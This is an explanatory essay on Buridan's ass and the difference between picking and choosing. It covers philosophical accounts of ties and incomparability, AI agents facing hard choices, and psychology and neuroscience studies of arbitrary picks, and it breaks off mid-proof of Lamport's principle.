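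There are several problems with saying that she does. She has learned nothing new about either bakery, so if she now judges that Mill Street is better, she has no evidence for it. If she can change her judgement without new evidence, it is also unclear why she shouldn't change it back a minute later, yet people normally reconsider a settled plan only when they learn something new. We could say that she prefers Mill Street without judging it preferable, but such preferences and judgements usually go together. Or we could suppose she has some further motive for giving herself a preference, but that is a complicated motive to attribute to someone deciding where to have lunch.

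Suppose a woman can have lunch at only one of two bakeries, and she judges them equally good. The American philosopher Donald Davidson tied intention to an overall judgement in favour of an action, and his theory faces a dilemma in this case. If she only has to judge that an option is at least as good as any other, then she intends to have lunch at both bakeries, although she knows she can't. If she must judge that it is better, she intends to have lunch at neither. Another philosopher, Michael Bratman, treats intentions as parts of plans, which people use to coordinate what they do later. This helps to explain why settling on one bakery is useful, but not how she comes to settle on the one on Mill Street in particular.

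Ties look even more awkward for the theory Chislenko (2016) defends in *Intention and Normative Belief*, on which an intention to go to the shop simply is a belief that one ought to go. The shopper doesn't believe that she ought to take the left can. Chislenko answers that people in this position can decide to act non-intentionally. The shopper believes that she ought to "just pick", and this belief accounts for her intention. She then takes the left can without intending to take that can in particular. *A Solution for Buridan's Ass* (2016), in the journal *Ethics*, also presents this answer.

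This is convincing for someone who takes a sweet from a bowl. She meant to take a sweet, but she would probably not say that she meant to take that one. It is less convincing for the woman picking a bakery. She tells her friend to come to Mill Street, catches the right bus and gets off at the right stop, so it would be very odd to say that she doesn't intend to go there. Chislenko could reply that only her first step was non-intentional, and that once her friend is on the way, she really ought to go to Mill Street. That seems right about the later steps. But she already seems to intend to go there once she has settled on Mill Street, before she tells anyone and so before she has that extra reason.

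### Picking a door and believing in a treasure

Ties seem to work differently for beliefs than for actions. Someone who faces the two doors may reasonably open the left one, but it would be unreasonable for her to believe that the treasure is behind it. Dellsén and Sharadin make the same point with an ass that knows one bale contains more hay but not which one. The ass may go to either bale, but it should not believe that the left one has more hay.

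The philosophers Gilbert Harman and Pamela Hieronymi took this to show a difference between reasoning about what to do and reasoning about what to believe. Weintraub also draws the contrast, saying that with beliefs, we rationally should pass up an option that is at least as good as any other. Dellsén and Sharadin object that Hieronymi and Weintraub leave the difference unexplained.

Part of the explanation may be that an ass that goes to neither of two equal bales starves for no good reason, whereas it can remain undecided between two answers and has good reason to when the evidence is evenly balanced. The person at the doors can also act perfectly well without deciding where the treasure is. She gives each door a probability of one half and opens one.

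Dellsén and Sharadin deny that there is a difference. They argue that we should compare beliefs with intentions, not with actions, since beliefs and intentions are both about something and both come in degrees. In an example they borrow, a tourist named Susan strongly intends to visit each of 20 cathedrals but can afford to enter only 19, so she also strongly intends to skip one. Her intentions would be inconsistent if intentions were all-or-nothing, but they can be consistent if intentions come in degrees.

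They then propose that it is rational to intend one thing more strongly than another only if one has stronger reasons to intend it. The ass should therefore intend to go left exactly as strongly as it intends to go right, just as it should be equally confident that each bale is the bigger one. It should also very strongly intend to go to one bale or the other. Going left is rational as long as the ass could rationally intend to go left at least as strongly as to go right. On this account, people can pick which action to take, but they should not pick how strongly they intend each one.

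They acknowledge that some readers will doubt that intentions come in degrees, and ask them to treat the argument as conditional. But the bakeries are a difficult case even for someone who accepts degrees. The woman has settled on Mill Street, and her intention to go there seems much stronger than any intention to go to the other bakery, although she has no stronger reason to go there. If she intended both equally, she would not know what to tell her friend.

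The shopper at the shelf is an easier case for them, because their principle compares the strengths of two intentions and so doesn't apply to someone who has no intention about one of the options. If the shopper's attention lands on one can, as Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser suggest, she may form an intention to take it and never form one about the can beside it. The woman who thought about both bakeries is less likely to be in that position.

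### Do people pick their values?

Near the end of their paper, Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser suggest that picking, rather than choosing, may underlie "the very core of our being what we are". Ben-Menahem regards this as the paper's most important claim.

In her later work on big decisions, Ullmann-Margalit similarly argued that people give reasons from within a framework of values, so they can't use those reasons to justify the framework itself. Someone who wonders whether to be moral, for example, can't settle it by appealing to moral reasons, because that would assume what they set out to justify. If choosing means acting on reasons, people can't choose their most basic values.

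Ben-Menahem agrees that people often make big decisions without much reasoning, but denies that they have to. She objects that the argument treats a person's values like the axioms of a deductive system, when nobody's beliefs are so neatly organised. She points to people who became disillusioned with communism or with life on a kibbutz. They generally saw where their ideology had led, disliked the result, and only then began to doubt its foundations.

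Another problem with the suggestion is that picking requires indifference, and someone who can't justify a value may still not be indifferent to it. A person who can't say why honesty matters, except by repeating that it does, would not usually have been just as happy to be dishonest, whereas the shopper would have been just as happy with another can. So even if Ullmann-Margalit is right that people don't choose their deepest values, it doesn't follow that they pick them.

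Her own account of big decisions in *Opting* also makes them look unlike picking. She holds that the rejected option keeps a "shadow presence" in a person's life and may become a measure of how well that life has gone. A musician who gave up mathematics may wonder about it for decades, which would be strange if the two careers had been as interchangeable as cans of soup.

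## Two careers: when neither is better and they are not equal

When a person cannot decide between two careers, they are usually not equally good, even if she says they are, and a small change to one of the offers can show this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, so the case looks like that of the two cups.

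### An extra thousand dollars

Suppose the law firm offers her $90,000 a year and the orchestra $60,000, and that after months of thought she prefers neither. The firm then adds $1,000 a year. She is pleased, but she still doesn't prefer law. We can now argue as follows:

1. Law at $90,000 is neither better nor worse for her than the clarinet.
2. Law at $91,000 is better than law at $90,000.
3. Law at $91,000 is still not better than the clarinet.
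4. If law at $90,000 and the clarinet were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other.
5. Therefore they are not equally good.

If each career had been worth exactly 70 to her and the raise was worth 0.1, law would have risen to 70.1 and she would have preferred it. Suppose instead that she would start to prefer law only at $115,000, and would prefer the clarinet only if law paid less than $75,000. She then has no preference across a $40,000 range of salaries. In a true tie, that range would be a single salary.

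Luce, whose coffee drinker could not taste small differences in sugar, published an early version of this argument in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. The philosopher Ruth Chang later named it the Small Improvement Argument. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she applies it to a diner who finds neither lemon sorbet nor apple pie tastier and still has no preference after adding whipped cream to the pie. Chang says that if the cream makes too little difference to notice, the diner should add more until the pie is definitely better than it was without cream.

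This precaution is not quite enough. If the diner overlooks any difference up to δ, the sorbet may already be ahead by almost δ. Improving the pie by slightly more than δ would then put it barely ahead, and the diner would overlook that lead too. Only an improvement of more than 2δ guarantees that the diner will notice the pie is better. For this to explain the woman's $40,000 range, she would have to overlook differences worth up to $20,000 a year. She noticed a raise of $1,000 when comparing one law job with another, but she may be much worse at comparing law with music.

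### Why the raise might not settle it

Calling the careers incomparable, in the broad sense used so far, only describes the pattern. *Parity versus Ignorance* distinguishes four explanations of it.

On Raz's view the careers are incomparable in a stricter sense, because no comparison between them holds. Chang thinks that they do compare, but in a fourth way besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being *on a par*. On her account, if one option is better, the difference in value between the two is larger than zero and favours that option. If they are equal, the difference is zero. If they are on a par, the difference is larger than zero but favours neither, because the options are good in such different ways. Two options that are each on a par with a third therefore need not be on a par with each other. Pie with cream and plain pie are both on a par with sorbet, but pie with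 cream is better than plain pie.

Chang's main argument that such options are comparable starts with Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and they don't seem equally creative. She imagines a row of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. If one small step can never turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart must be comparable with everyone in the row, including Michelangelo. But arguments of this form are risky. Losing one hair never seems to make a man bald, so the same reasoning would imply that no man can go bald by losing one hair at a time.

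The third explanation, vagueness, is also modeled on baldness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't help. In the same way, it may be neither true nor false that law is the better career for this woman. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the test cannot distinguish incomparability from this kind of vagueness. The philosopher John Broome went further and argued that vagueness rules out incomparability. His argument relies on a principle about comparative words to which other philosophers have found many counterexamples, so it is not a good reason to reject incomparability.

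The remaining explanation is that one career is better and the woman doesn't know which. Perhaps law becomes the better career at exactly $93,400 and she cannot find this out. *Parity versus Ignorance* defends this view, which philosophers often mention but rarely argue for. Chang replies that a diner who has just tasted both desserts is the authority on which tastes better to her, so she can hardly be ignorant of it. Chang also argues that people can be certain enough for practical purposes about larger matters, just as someone on the way to work can be sure enough that the kitchen lights are off that they don't turn back.

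The dessert is a good example, but Chang allows for a margin of error even there, and the margin may be wider between sorbet and pie than between two slices of pie. The kitchen lights example supports Chang's argument less, because the woman choosing between careers may be certain enough to stop deliberating without being certain that neither career is better.

More experience would give some evidence of whether ignorance explains her range. If a year in each job narrowed it from $40,000 to $5,000, ignorance had caused most of it. If the range stayed as wide as before, a defender of the ignorance view could still say that nobody can remove this ignorance. All four explanations predict the same answers to the same offers, so an observer who knows only what she accepts and refuses can rule out a true tie but can't tell which explanation is right.

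### Optimal and maximal options

The woman has to take a job even though philosophers still disagree about why she has no preference. The economist Amartya Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, used the term "decisional inescapability" to mean that people may have to act whether or not they have finished judging. He argued that they can still act reasonably, as long as they don't insist on finding a best option.

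In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) explains the difference by calling an option *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other option, and *maximal* if no other option is better. Every optimal option is maximal, but a maximal option need not be optimal, as we can see by adding a clearly worse option to each of our cases.

| Options | Optimal | Maximal |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical cans of soup and a leaking one | Both sound cans | Both sound cans |
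| Law, the clarinet and a dull job in telephone sales | None | Law and the clarinet |

If a consistent ranking covers every pair of options, the optimal and maximal options are the same. They can differ when some pair has no ranking, and Sen thinks careful reasoning can leave a pair unranked. In his example, Ashraf can stop terrorists from destroying the empty ancient city of Nineveh or from killing a thousand people somewhere else, but not both. He may think it through as far as anyone could and still judge neither outcome at least as bad as the other. But he can still rank both above the destruction of all Iraq, so he has good reason to prevent one of the two rather than let something worse happen.

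Sen reads the story of the ass in the same way. One haystack was probably larger or tastier, but the ass couldn't tell which, and it starved because it waited to identify the best one. Both stacks were maximal and starving was not, so it should have gone to either. Sen prefers this to the usual reading, in which the ass is indifferent. An indifferent ass had nothing to lose by going to either stack, so it would have been even more foolish to starve.

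But the ass's options can be comparable even if it doesn't know which stack is larger. If it thinks each stack is equally likely to be the larger one, it expects the same amount of hay from both. That is a true tie, like the two doors with a treasure behind one of them, and both stacks are optimal by the ass's estimate. Sen's reading holds only if the ass can't assign probabilities, or if the stacks differ in kind, such as a big dry one and a small fresh one.

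Accepting any maximal option can also lose money over time. Suppose the woman joins the orchestra at $60,000. A law firm later offers her $89,000, which is no worse than the clarinet, so she moves. Another orchestra then offers $59,000, which is no worse than law, so she moves again. Finally she pays $500 to return to her first orchestra, because its salary is higher, and ends up where she started with $500 less. A person whose options were tied would have refused the first move, because an offer slightly worse than one of two equal options is worse than both.

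Broome answers that someone who takes the clarinet over law at $90,000 has already rejected law at $89,000. She may change her mind, but then she should disown her earlier decision rather than endorse both. Others point out that a career needs years of continued effort, so a person who keeps switching gets little of what made either career attractive. That is a good reason not to switch, but only once she has started one of them.

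### Committing, drifting and picking

Sen accepts that someone choosing between careers can't work out by reasoning alone which maximal option to take. It seems to follow that she may pick, as the shopper does. Chang disagrees, and holds that the response depends on how the options are related. If one is better, a rational person chooses it. If they are equal, she picks. If they are strictly incomparable, she can only "plump" for one, which Chang regards as outside rational action. If they are on a par, she can commit herself to one of them or drift into it.

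Committing, in Chang's sense, creates a new reason. The woman puts her will behind some feature of a career, such as the excitement of performing, and this feature then counts for more than it did. She may then have most reason to become a clarinettist, although someone else in her position could commit to financial security and have most reason to become a lawyer. Unlike a promise, such a commitment does not need anyone else to accept it. She can withdraw it if she no longer stands behind it.

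This account explains why she might stay in the orchestra when the next law firm calls better than it explains why she joined. Before she committed herself, nothing favoured committing to excitement over committing to security. If something had, the careers would not have been on a par. So she seems to have picked her commitment, as the shopper picked which can to assign to heads. Chang could reply that this is what the will is for, but al-Ghazali said much the same about the man and the two dates, and that also left open why he took one rather than the other.

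Chang thinks it would be irrational to toss a coin between the two careers, but rational to drift into law because it is the easiest path or would please one's parents. It's hard to see why the coin is worse. Ease and parental approval are at least features of a legal career, but if they matter to the woman, she has already counted them in comparing the careers. If they don't matter to her, they give her no more reason to choose law than the coin does.

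In *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, Chang (2012) criticises the rival view, which she attributes to Raz, that a choice is justified as long as no alternative is better. Raz adds that someone who can't compare a pear with a banana may take the pear because she wants it. Chang objects that if wanting the pear matters, the chooser should have counted it when she compared the fruit, and if it doesn't matter, bringing it in changes the question. The objection works if wanting the pear is supposed to be a further reason, but not against someone who simply picks the pear, because her wanting it may be only what causes her choice.

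Still, most people would think badly of someone who picked a career as casually as a pear. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) offers an explanation that does not depend on how the options compare. It argues that philosophers have looked only at the reasons for each option, but that there can also be a *reason to choose* rather than pick, and that this reason may lie in the choice itself. For example, the woman has a reason to take her decision seriously because it will shape the next forty years of her life, and this reason favours neither law nor music.

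This seems right, and it separates how the options compare from how much the decision matters, which Chang's scheme joins. A decision between equal options can be grave. In *The Balance and Weight of Reasons*, Makins (2023) gives the case of Odysseus, who must steer within reach of either a six-headed monster or a whirlpool and has equally strong reasons against each. Choosing between two breakfasts can be trivial even when they are incomparable. So the small-improvement test is a poor guide to when picking is acceptable.

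If the woman has thought as hard as she usefully can and her reasons still favour neither career, she can't act on her reason to choose unless she finds or creates a new reason to favour one. Her reason to choose can justify months of deliberation, but not putting off work forever. *Hard Choices and Ultimate Ends* proposes a compromise in which plumping is wrong but picking is legitimate, even when a person values the options as ultimate ends.

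### An agent with a single score

Many decision-making programs give each option a single score and choose the highest. A self-driving car's planner, for instance, may add up weighted penalties for danger, discomfort and delay. Engineers tuned the weights in tests, and nobody defends them as ethically correct. The philosopher Kangyu Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that such an agent cannot recognise incomparable options. Given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so the agent can represent only a preference or a tie.

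Suppose a program advising a woman on her career rates law 8 for income and 4 for artistic satisfaction, and the clarinet 4 and 8. If it weights income and satisfaction equally, both careers score 6. If law's income rating then rises to 8.1, law scores 6.05. This small improvement makes the program favor law, as it would in a true tie, even if the woman would still have no preference.

Another common method, Pareto optimisation, keeps the objectives separate and discards an option only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. It keeps both careers, but it also keeps options that a person finds exactly equal and some that are very unequal. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. The method can't discard the cake, because it is better on the objective of eating cake.

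Wang calls this the *identification problem* and gives three reasons to care about it. If no exact weighting of values such as fairness and efficiency is correct, a program that requires an exact weighting can't represent those values faithfully. People may also distrust an agent that never finds a decision hard. Finally, developers who train an agent on people's selections may misread the data, because someone who went to Lisbon rather than Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon, picked it, or come to prefer it by thinking further.

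Wang grants that older software had the same limitation and that nobody complained, but thinks it matters more for agents with wider tasks and less supervision. Language models complicate the argument because they can readily describe a decision as hard. Wang replies that they are predicting text rather than weighing options, even when they can act. This reply is more convincing for a model that gives travel advice than for one that books the flight, because the second model has selected a city, however it did so. Wang's stronger point is that the studies that test language models as decision-makers treat every pair of options as either ranked or tied, so they could not have detected incomparability.

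The remedy Wang explores is an ensemble, a group of scoring models with slightly different weights that must agree unanimously. Here is how it would work with two models for the careers:

| Option | Score with income weighted 0.45 | Score with income weighted 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarinet | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| Law, income rated 8 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Law, income rated 8.1 | 5.845 | 6.255 |
| Law, income rated 9 | 6.25 | 6.75 |

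With law at 8, the two models rank the careers differently, so the agent classes the careers as incomparable. The rankings still differ when law is raised to 8.1, as the small-improvement test requires, but at 9 both models rank law higher. Two identical law jobs would get equal scores from both models, so the agent could recognise them as tied.

The ensemble cannot detect a tie between unlike options, such as a bundle of apples and a bundle of oranges that a person values exactly the same. With two objectives and two different weightings, both models can score a pair as equal only if the options have the same rating on each objective. Someone must also decide how far apart the weights should be, and anyone who thinks these cases are vague will doubt that 0.45 is a better limit than 0.44.

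An agent that has identified a hard choice still has to do something about it. Wang considers three possibilities:

- **Ask a person.** Chang favours this, and would have the machine stop and wait. Wang objects that a car can't hand over every hard choice in traffic.
- **Pick at random.** This is quick, cheap and possibly fair, but Wang thinks it unsuitable for some grave decisions. It also breaks the causal link between the agent's internal state and the result, which would weaken any claim that the agent is accountable. The people who programmed it to randomise would still be answerable for that.
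- **Resolve the choice.** The agent would revise its own objectives until it preferred one option, as Wang believes people do when they deliberate. Wang holds that no known technology allows this in the way people do it, and calls the gap the *resolution problem*.

Wang leaves open whether anyone should try to solve the resolution problem, because an agent that can revise its objectives may revise them in ways its makers would not want. Such an agent might also still have to pick. If its existing objectives gave it no more reason to move to 0.55 than to 0.45, it would have to pick its new weights before it could use them to choose a career.

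## Identical stockings and arbitrary movements: what settles people's picks

Psychologists can't directly observe what breaks a tie in a person's mind, so they have to infer it from what the person picks and how they explain the pick afterwards.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known evidence is an accidental finding from two studies described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson tried, without success, to manipulate the smell of some clothes and found that the order of the clothes mattered instead. In one study, presented as a consumer survey, 52 people in a shop looked at a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which pair was the best quality.

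People named the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Wilson and Nisbett's fuller 1978 report gives the shares from left to right as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%, or 6, 9, 16 and 21 people. If position made no difference, we would expect about 13 people to name each pair, and chance would produce a spread this uneven less than twice in a hundred tries. This is fairly good evidence of a *position effect*, a tendency to select an option because of where it is, but 52 people are too few to measure the effect's size well. In the other study, 378 people compared four different nightgowns, and again a disproportionate number favoured the one on the right.

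When the interviewers asked people for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. They cited features such as softness or colour (Bortolotti 2017, *Stranger than Fiction*). When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misunderstood the question or were dealing with a madman.

The stockings were identical, but the people judging them didn't know that, so they may not have been picking. Bortolotti imagines three people who all say they took the rightmost pair because it was the brightest. Sylvia did see it as the brightest and took it for that reason, so her explanation is correct even though her belief about the stockings is false. Roberto took it because of its position and thought of brightness only when someone asked. He is *confabulating*, which means sincerely giving an explanation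 that he has no good evidence for. Swati thought the interviewer wanted a justification, so she named something that is generally good in stockings. Bortolotti thinks most people in the study were like Roberto, but allows that some may have been like Sylvia or Swati. Any who were like Sylvia chose their stockings, although for a mistaken reason.

Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that position may have mattered only because it affected the order in which people looked. Suppose a shopper works from left to right and prefers each new pair as long as it is no worse than the last. She will end up with the rightmost of four identical pairs, and she can truthfully say that she went by quality. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves similarly suggested that shoppers habitually hold off on choosing the first things they see.

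This rule is too strict, because 60% of people named a different pair. If each shopper instead switches to each new pair with a probability of 0.4, the chances of ending with each pair, from left to right, are about 22%, 14%, 24% and 40%. The 22% for the leftmost pair is higher than the 12% that Wilson and Nisbett found, but the sample is too small to rule this version out.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection on related grounds. It argues that sceptics expect introspection to reveal the psychological causes of a decision process, when its proper target is the process itself. This defence seems fair. A shopper may know that she compared the pairs for softness without knowing why the last pair seemed softest. But if it seemed softest because of the order, she still doesn't know what broke the tie.

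### Supermarket shelves and campus paths

Shoppers who know that the items are identical are a clearer case of picking. *Choices from Identical Options* (Christenfeld, 1995) reports six studies. In three of them, people picked a product from a grocery shelf, a bathroom stall or a box to mark on a questionnaire, and in each case they tended to avoid the ends. When a product stood in four rows, 71% of purchases came from the middle two, compared with the roughly 50% expected if position had made no difference.

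The other three studies gave the opposite result. People solved mazes, planned routes on maps or walked around campus, and could take any of several routes equal in length and number of turns. They avoided the middle routes and took the first or the last, most often the last. Christenfeld suggests that both patterns may save mental effort. For example, someone who keeps walking straight until she has to turn will take the last route without having to consider the others.

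So people who pick do not take each option equally often. The purchases from the four rows are enough to show this, though the economist Michael Bacharach also studied such decisions in *Choice without preference* (2001), an unpublished manuscript that Stone cites. The purchases are much less useful for predicting what one person will do. If the middle two rows are equally popular, someone who always bets on one of them will be right a little over 35% of the time, compared with 25% for a blind guess. We also can't tell from the figures whether every shopper slightly favours the middle or a minority always takes from it.

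An observer also has to know what kind of selection it is, because the favored position varies. Bar-Hillel (2015), in *Position Effects in Choice From Simultaneous Displays*, notes that restaurant dishes do better at the beginning or end of a menu, multiple-choice answers do better in the middle, and candidates do best at the top of a ballot. Bar-Hillel explains the preference for the middle largely by ease of reach, physical or mental. *Reachability Does Not Explain the Middle Preference* replies that people treat pleasant and unpleasant items differently, which ease of reach would not explain. It proposes instead that people use a rule of thumb: the best items are in the middle.

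On either explanation, some of these selections may not be pure picks. If the middle can is easier to reach, the shopper has a slight reason to take it. If she believes shops put the best cans in the middle, she also has a reason, though probably a bad one. But if she knows the cans are the same and reaches for the middle out of habit, she is still picking.

Her habit also does her no harm, because nobody gains by guessing which can she will take. But a habit can be a disadvantage in what *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions* (2020), following Bar-Hillel, calls an interactive choice, where the result depends on what another interested person does. Someone who tends to open with rock in rock, paper, scissors will lose to an opponent who has noticed.

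### Libet's arbitrary movements

Neuroscientists have studied what happens in the brain before a pick. In the 1980s, the American physiologist Benjamin Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it. No moment was better than any other, so they had to pick one, much as al-Ghazali's God had to pick a moment to create the world.

Libet recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people watched a rotating clock and noted when they first became aware of intending to move. Earlier researchers had found that a slow build-up of negative voltage, the *readiness potential*, precedes such movements. In Libet's experiment it began about 350 milliseconds before the reported intention, according to *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* (2025). Libet concluded that the brain starts such actions unconsciously, but thought people could still consciously veto them. Others took the result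 as evidence against free will.

This has two main problems. First, it relies on people timing their own intentions with a clock, which Maoz and colleagues consider highly problematic. They also point out that watching a clock affects the size of the readiness potential. Second, the start of the build-up may not be a decision.

Libet's results were about when people moved, whereas the ass's problem is which way to go. *There Is No Free Won't* describes a study in which Soon and colleagues could use brain activity to predict which hand people would use, several seconds before they consciously decided. This doesn't show that the brain had already decided, because if its activity slightly favours the left hand, a researcher can predict "left" more often than chance while the outcome is still open.

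### How noise can settle a tie

In 2012, the neuroscientist Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed that the readiness potential comes from background noise. In their model, an *accumulator* adds up random fluctuations in brain activity and a steady push from the person's general willingness to move at some point, while gradually losing some of what it has gathered. The person moves when the total crosses a threshold, and only the crossing counts as the decision. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* reports that this puts the decision about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people say they became aware of it.

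The gradual build-up then results from how researchers calculate the readiness potential. They line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity before it, which leaves out all the times when activity rose and no movement followed. Someone who studied a river only on the days before it flooded would also find the water rising, even if its level had risen and fallen at random all year.

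A simpler model shows how noise can settle which of two options a person takes. A variable x starts at 0 and changes at random, with no drift, so it is as likely to rise as to fall. The noise has a variance of s² per second. The person takes the right-hand option if x reaches +a first and the left-hand option if x reaches −a first.

The two sides are symmetrical, so each option has a probability of one half. We can also work out the mean decision time:

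1. While x is still between the thresholds, the average value of x² grows by s² per second.
2. When x reaches either threshold, x² equals a².
3. So s² multiplied by the mean decision time must equal a².
4. The mean decision time is therefore a²/s².

If a is 10 and s² is 100 per second, the mean time to reach a threshold is one second. Moving the thresholds twice as far from zero raises the mean to four seconds, while doubling the noise variance halves the mean.

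Although the mean is finite, no finite time covers every run, because the noise can always happen to push x back towards the middle. After the first half-second or so, the probability that x has not yet reached a threshold by time t is very close to

(4/π) × e^(−π²s²t / 8a²)

With a mean of one second, this gives:

| Time | Probability of still being undecided |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 37% |
| 2 seconds | 11% |
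| 5 seconds | 0.27% |
| 10 seconds | About 6 in a million |

The probability of a delay falls quickly with its length but never reaches zero, so noise of this kind does not guarantee a decision by a fixed deadline. Lamport argues that no such guarantee can exist.

The model can also produce uneven picks. If x starts at b instead of 0, the probability of taking the right-hand option is (a + b)/2a. When a is 10, starting at 0.8 raises this probability from 50% to 54%, and starting at 4 raises it to 70%. A habit of looking to the right first could shift the starting point without giving the person any reason to prefer the option there. Noise and position can therefore both influence the same pick.

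*Free Will and Neuroscience* describes a second experiment that Schurger and colleagues ran to test their model. People sometimes pressed a button at will and sometimes in response to a sound that they couldn't predict. Before their fastest responses to the sound, the voltage had already been building up for some time. They can't have been preparing for a sound they didn't expect, so the sound probably came when the activity happened to be close to the threshold.

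The noise account has difficulties too. In *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, Schurger (2018) points out that noise models usually assume white noise, in which each fluctuation is independent of the previous ones. He adds that real neural noise is correlated over long periods. If a fluctuation lasts, someone who could measure it would have a better chance of predicting the pick.

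In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) had people wait for a target to appear on a screen. In some blocks people could skip ahead when they wanted to, and in others the experimenters told them when to skip. Brain activity became more consistent from trial to trial before the skips that people timed themselves. An accumulator model could reproduce this only if its noise decreased before the action, so something more orderly than constant background noise seems to be involved. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (2026) still describes the function of the readiness potential as debated.

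### Key presses with and without consequences

Most deliberate decisions are unlike flexing a wrist at an arbitrary moment, so Maoz and colleagues used their donation experiment to test whether the readiness potential also appears when people have reasons for what they do. They looked for it before key presses that decided a donation and before key presses that made no difference.

People took 2.33 seconds on average when their decision had consequences and 0.99 seconds when it didn't. When it had consequences, they took longer to decide between organisations they had rated similarly (2.52 seconds) than between organisations they had rated very differently (2.13 seconds). When it didn't, the two times were almost the same (1.00 and 0.98 seconds), which suggests that people were not weighing up the organisations in those decisions, even unconsciously.

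The researchers found a clear readiness potential before the presses without consequences, but could not reliably detect one before the presses with consequences. Of the 18 people, 14 showed a significant slope in the voltage in the blocks without consequences, and 5 did in the blocks with consequences. A later signal, which reflects preparation to move a particular hand, was the same in both. People were therefore getting ready to press a key either way, so the readiness potential can't simply be a sign of getting ready to move.

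It is less certain that the readiness potential was completely absent from the consequential decisions. The first Bayesian analysis was inconclusive, and the evidence for absence became moderate only when the researchers measured the voltage against a different baseline. Consequential decisions also took longer, which might have affected the result, so the researchers compared each person's faster consequential decisions with their slower inconsequential ones. This reduced the average gap in decision time to 230 milliseconds, and the difference in the readiness potential remained. The researchers accept that the signal may be greatly weakened rather than absent.

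Maoz and colleagues also extended Schurger's model to cover which key people press. Each option has its own accumulator, and the person takes the option whose accumulator reaches 0.3 first. For pairs of organisations that people had rated very differently, these were the values that best fitted their behaviour:

| Type of decision | Push towards the higher-rated option | Push towards the other option | Leak | Noise |
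|---|---|---|---|---|
| With consequences | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Without consequences | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.22 |

Without noise, a leaky accumulator levels off where the push balances the leak, at the push divided by the leak. In the decisions with consequences, the two levels are about 0.44 and 0.12, so only the higher-rated option would reach 0.3. In the decisions without consequences, they are about 0.45 and 0.40, so both options would eventually reach 0.3, and the much larger noise strongly influences which gets there first.

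On these figures, the steady push would have been enough to make people press a key without noise, which mainly affects which key they press and when. Their position is close to that of the shopper who has a good reason to take a can of soup but no reason to take the one on the left.

The model is weaker evidence about decisions with consequences. Maoz and colleagues assumed that a separate process, based on how much people valued the organisations, settles those decisions, and they removed the threshold from the noise accumulators. These assumptions made it very unlikely that averaging back from the movement would produce the usual build-up. They don't claim that only their model would fit, and they leave open which part of the brain does the valuing.

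"Noise" here means every influence the model leaves out, and all of these may have ordinary physical causes. But they needn't be the small perceptions Leibniz took them to be, because a fluctuation in a nerve cell doesn't have to be a perception of anything.

### What people can know about their own picks

In another experiment, closer to ordinary picking, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words and later name things such as a detergent, where any detergent would do. Students who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the average share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%.

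Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the word pairs, but they almost never mentioned one when explaining an answer. They said, for instance, that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box. When the researchers asked about the word pairs, about a third of the students said that the words had probably affected them. But these reports didn't match the actual effects. For some answers, nobody reported an influence, and for at least one, more than twice as many students reported an influence as were probably affected.

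Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour much as an outsider would, by thinking of a plausible cause. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson et al., 2006) describes the test Nisbett and Wilson proposed, in which observers are told about the situation and asked to predict how people would react. If people explain their own behaviour more accurately than the observers do, they must have information that the observers lack. Nisbett and Wilson found little sign of such an advantage, but later researchers, including Gavanski and Hoffman in 1987, did find one.

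Someone who picks one of several identical cans of soup knows things that an observer may not, such as whether she cared which one she got and where she remembers looking. But she has no such knowledge of the fluctuations in her brain, and she may not notice a habit of reaching for the middle. The accurate answer to "Why that one?" is often "No reason, they were all the same". Bortolotti suggests that people may be reluctant to say so because offering a reason helps them see themselves as competent decision-makers.

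A person can still learn about her habits as an observer would, by keeping count. If she takes the left-hand cup on 30 of 40 mornings, she has good evidence that she tends to favor the left, since a fair coin would land heads at least 30 times in only about one of every 900 series of 40 tosses. But she can't tell from the count what settled her pick this morning.

Asking people to explain a pick can also change how they feel about it. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) studied people who had selected the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the photographs and asked people why they had chosen a face they had rejected. People later rated these faces as more attractive and were more likely to select them when choosing again. If this can happen with a face someone had liked less, it could presumably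 happen with one of two equal cups. A drinker who picked the left cup for no reason might, after being asked why, sincerely say that she prefers it.

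## A driver at a railway crossing: why no deadline can be guaranteed

A shopper picking a can of soup can take as long as she likes, but a driver at a railway crossing has to decide before the train arrives. Noise settles many picks, but it doesn't limit how long they can take. Lamport argues that no mechanism can make a discrete decision from a continuous input within a bounded time, meaning a single time limit that holds for every possible input. He calls this *Buridan's principle*.

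### The proof for the ass

The proof needs only a line with a bale at each end:

1. Put the bales at positions 0 and 1, and let A_t(x) be the position at time t of an ass that started at x.
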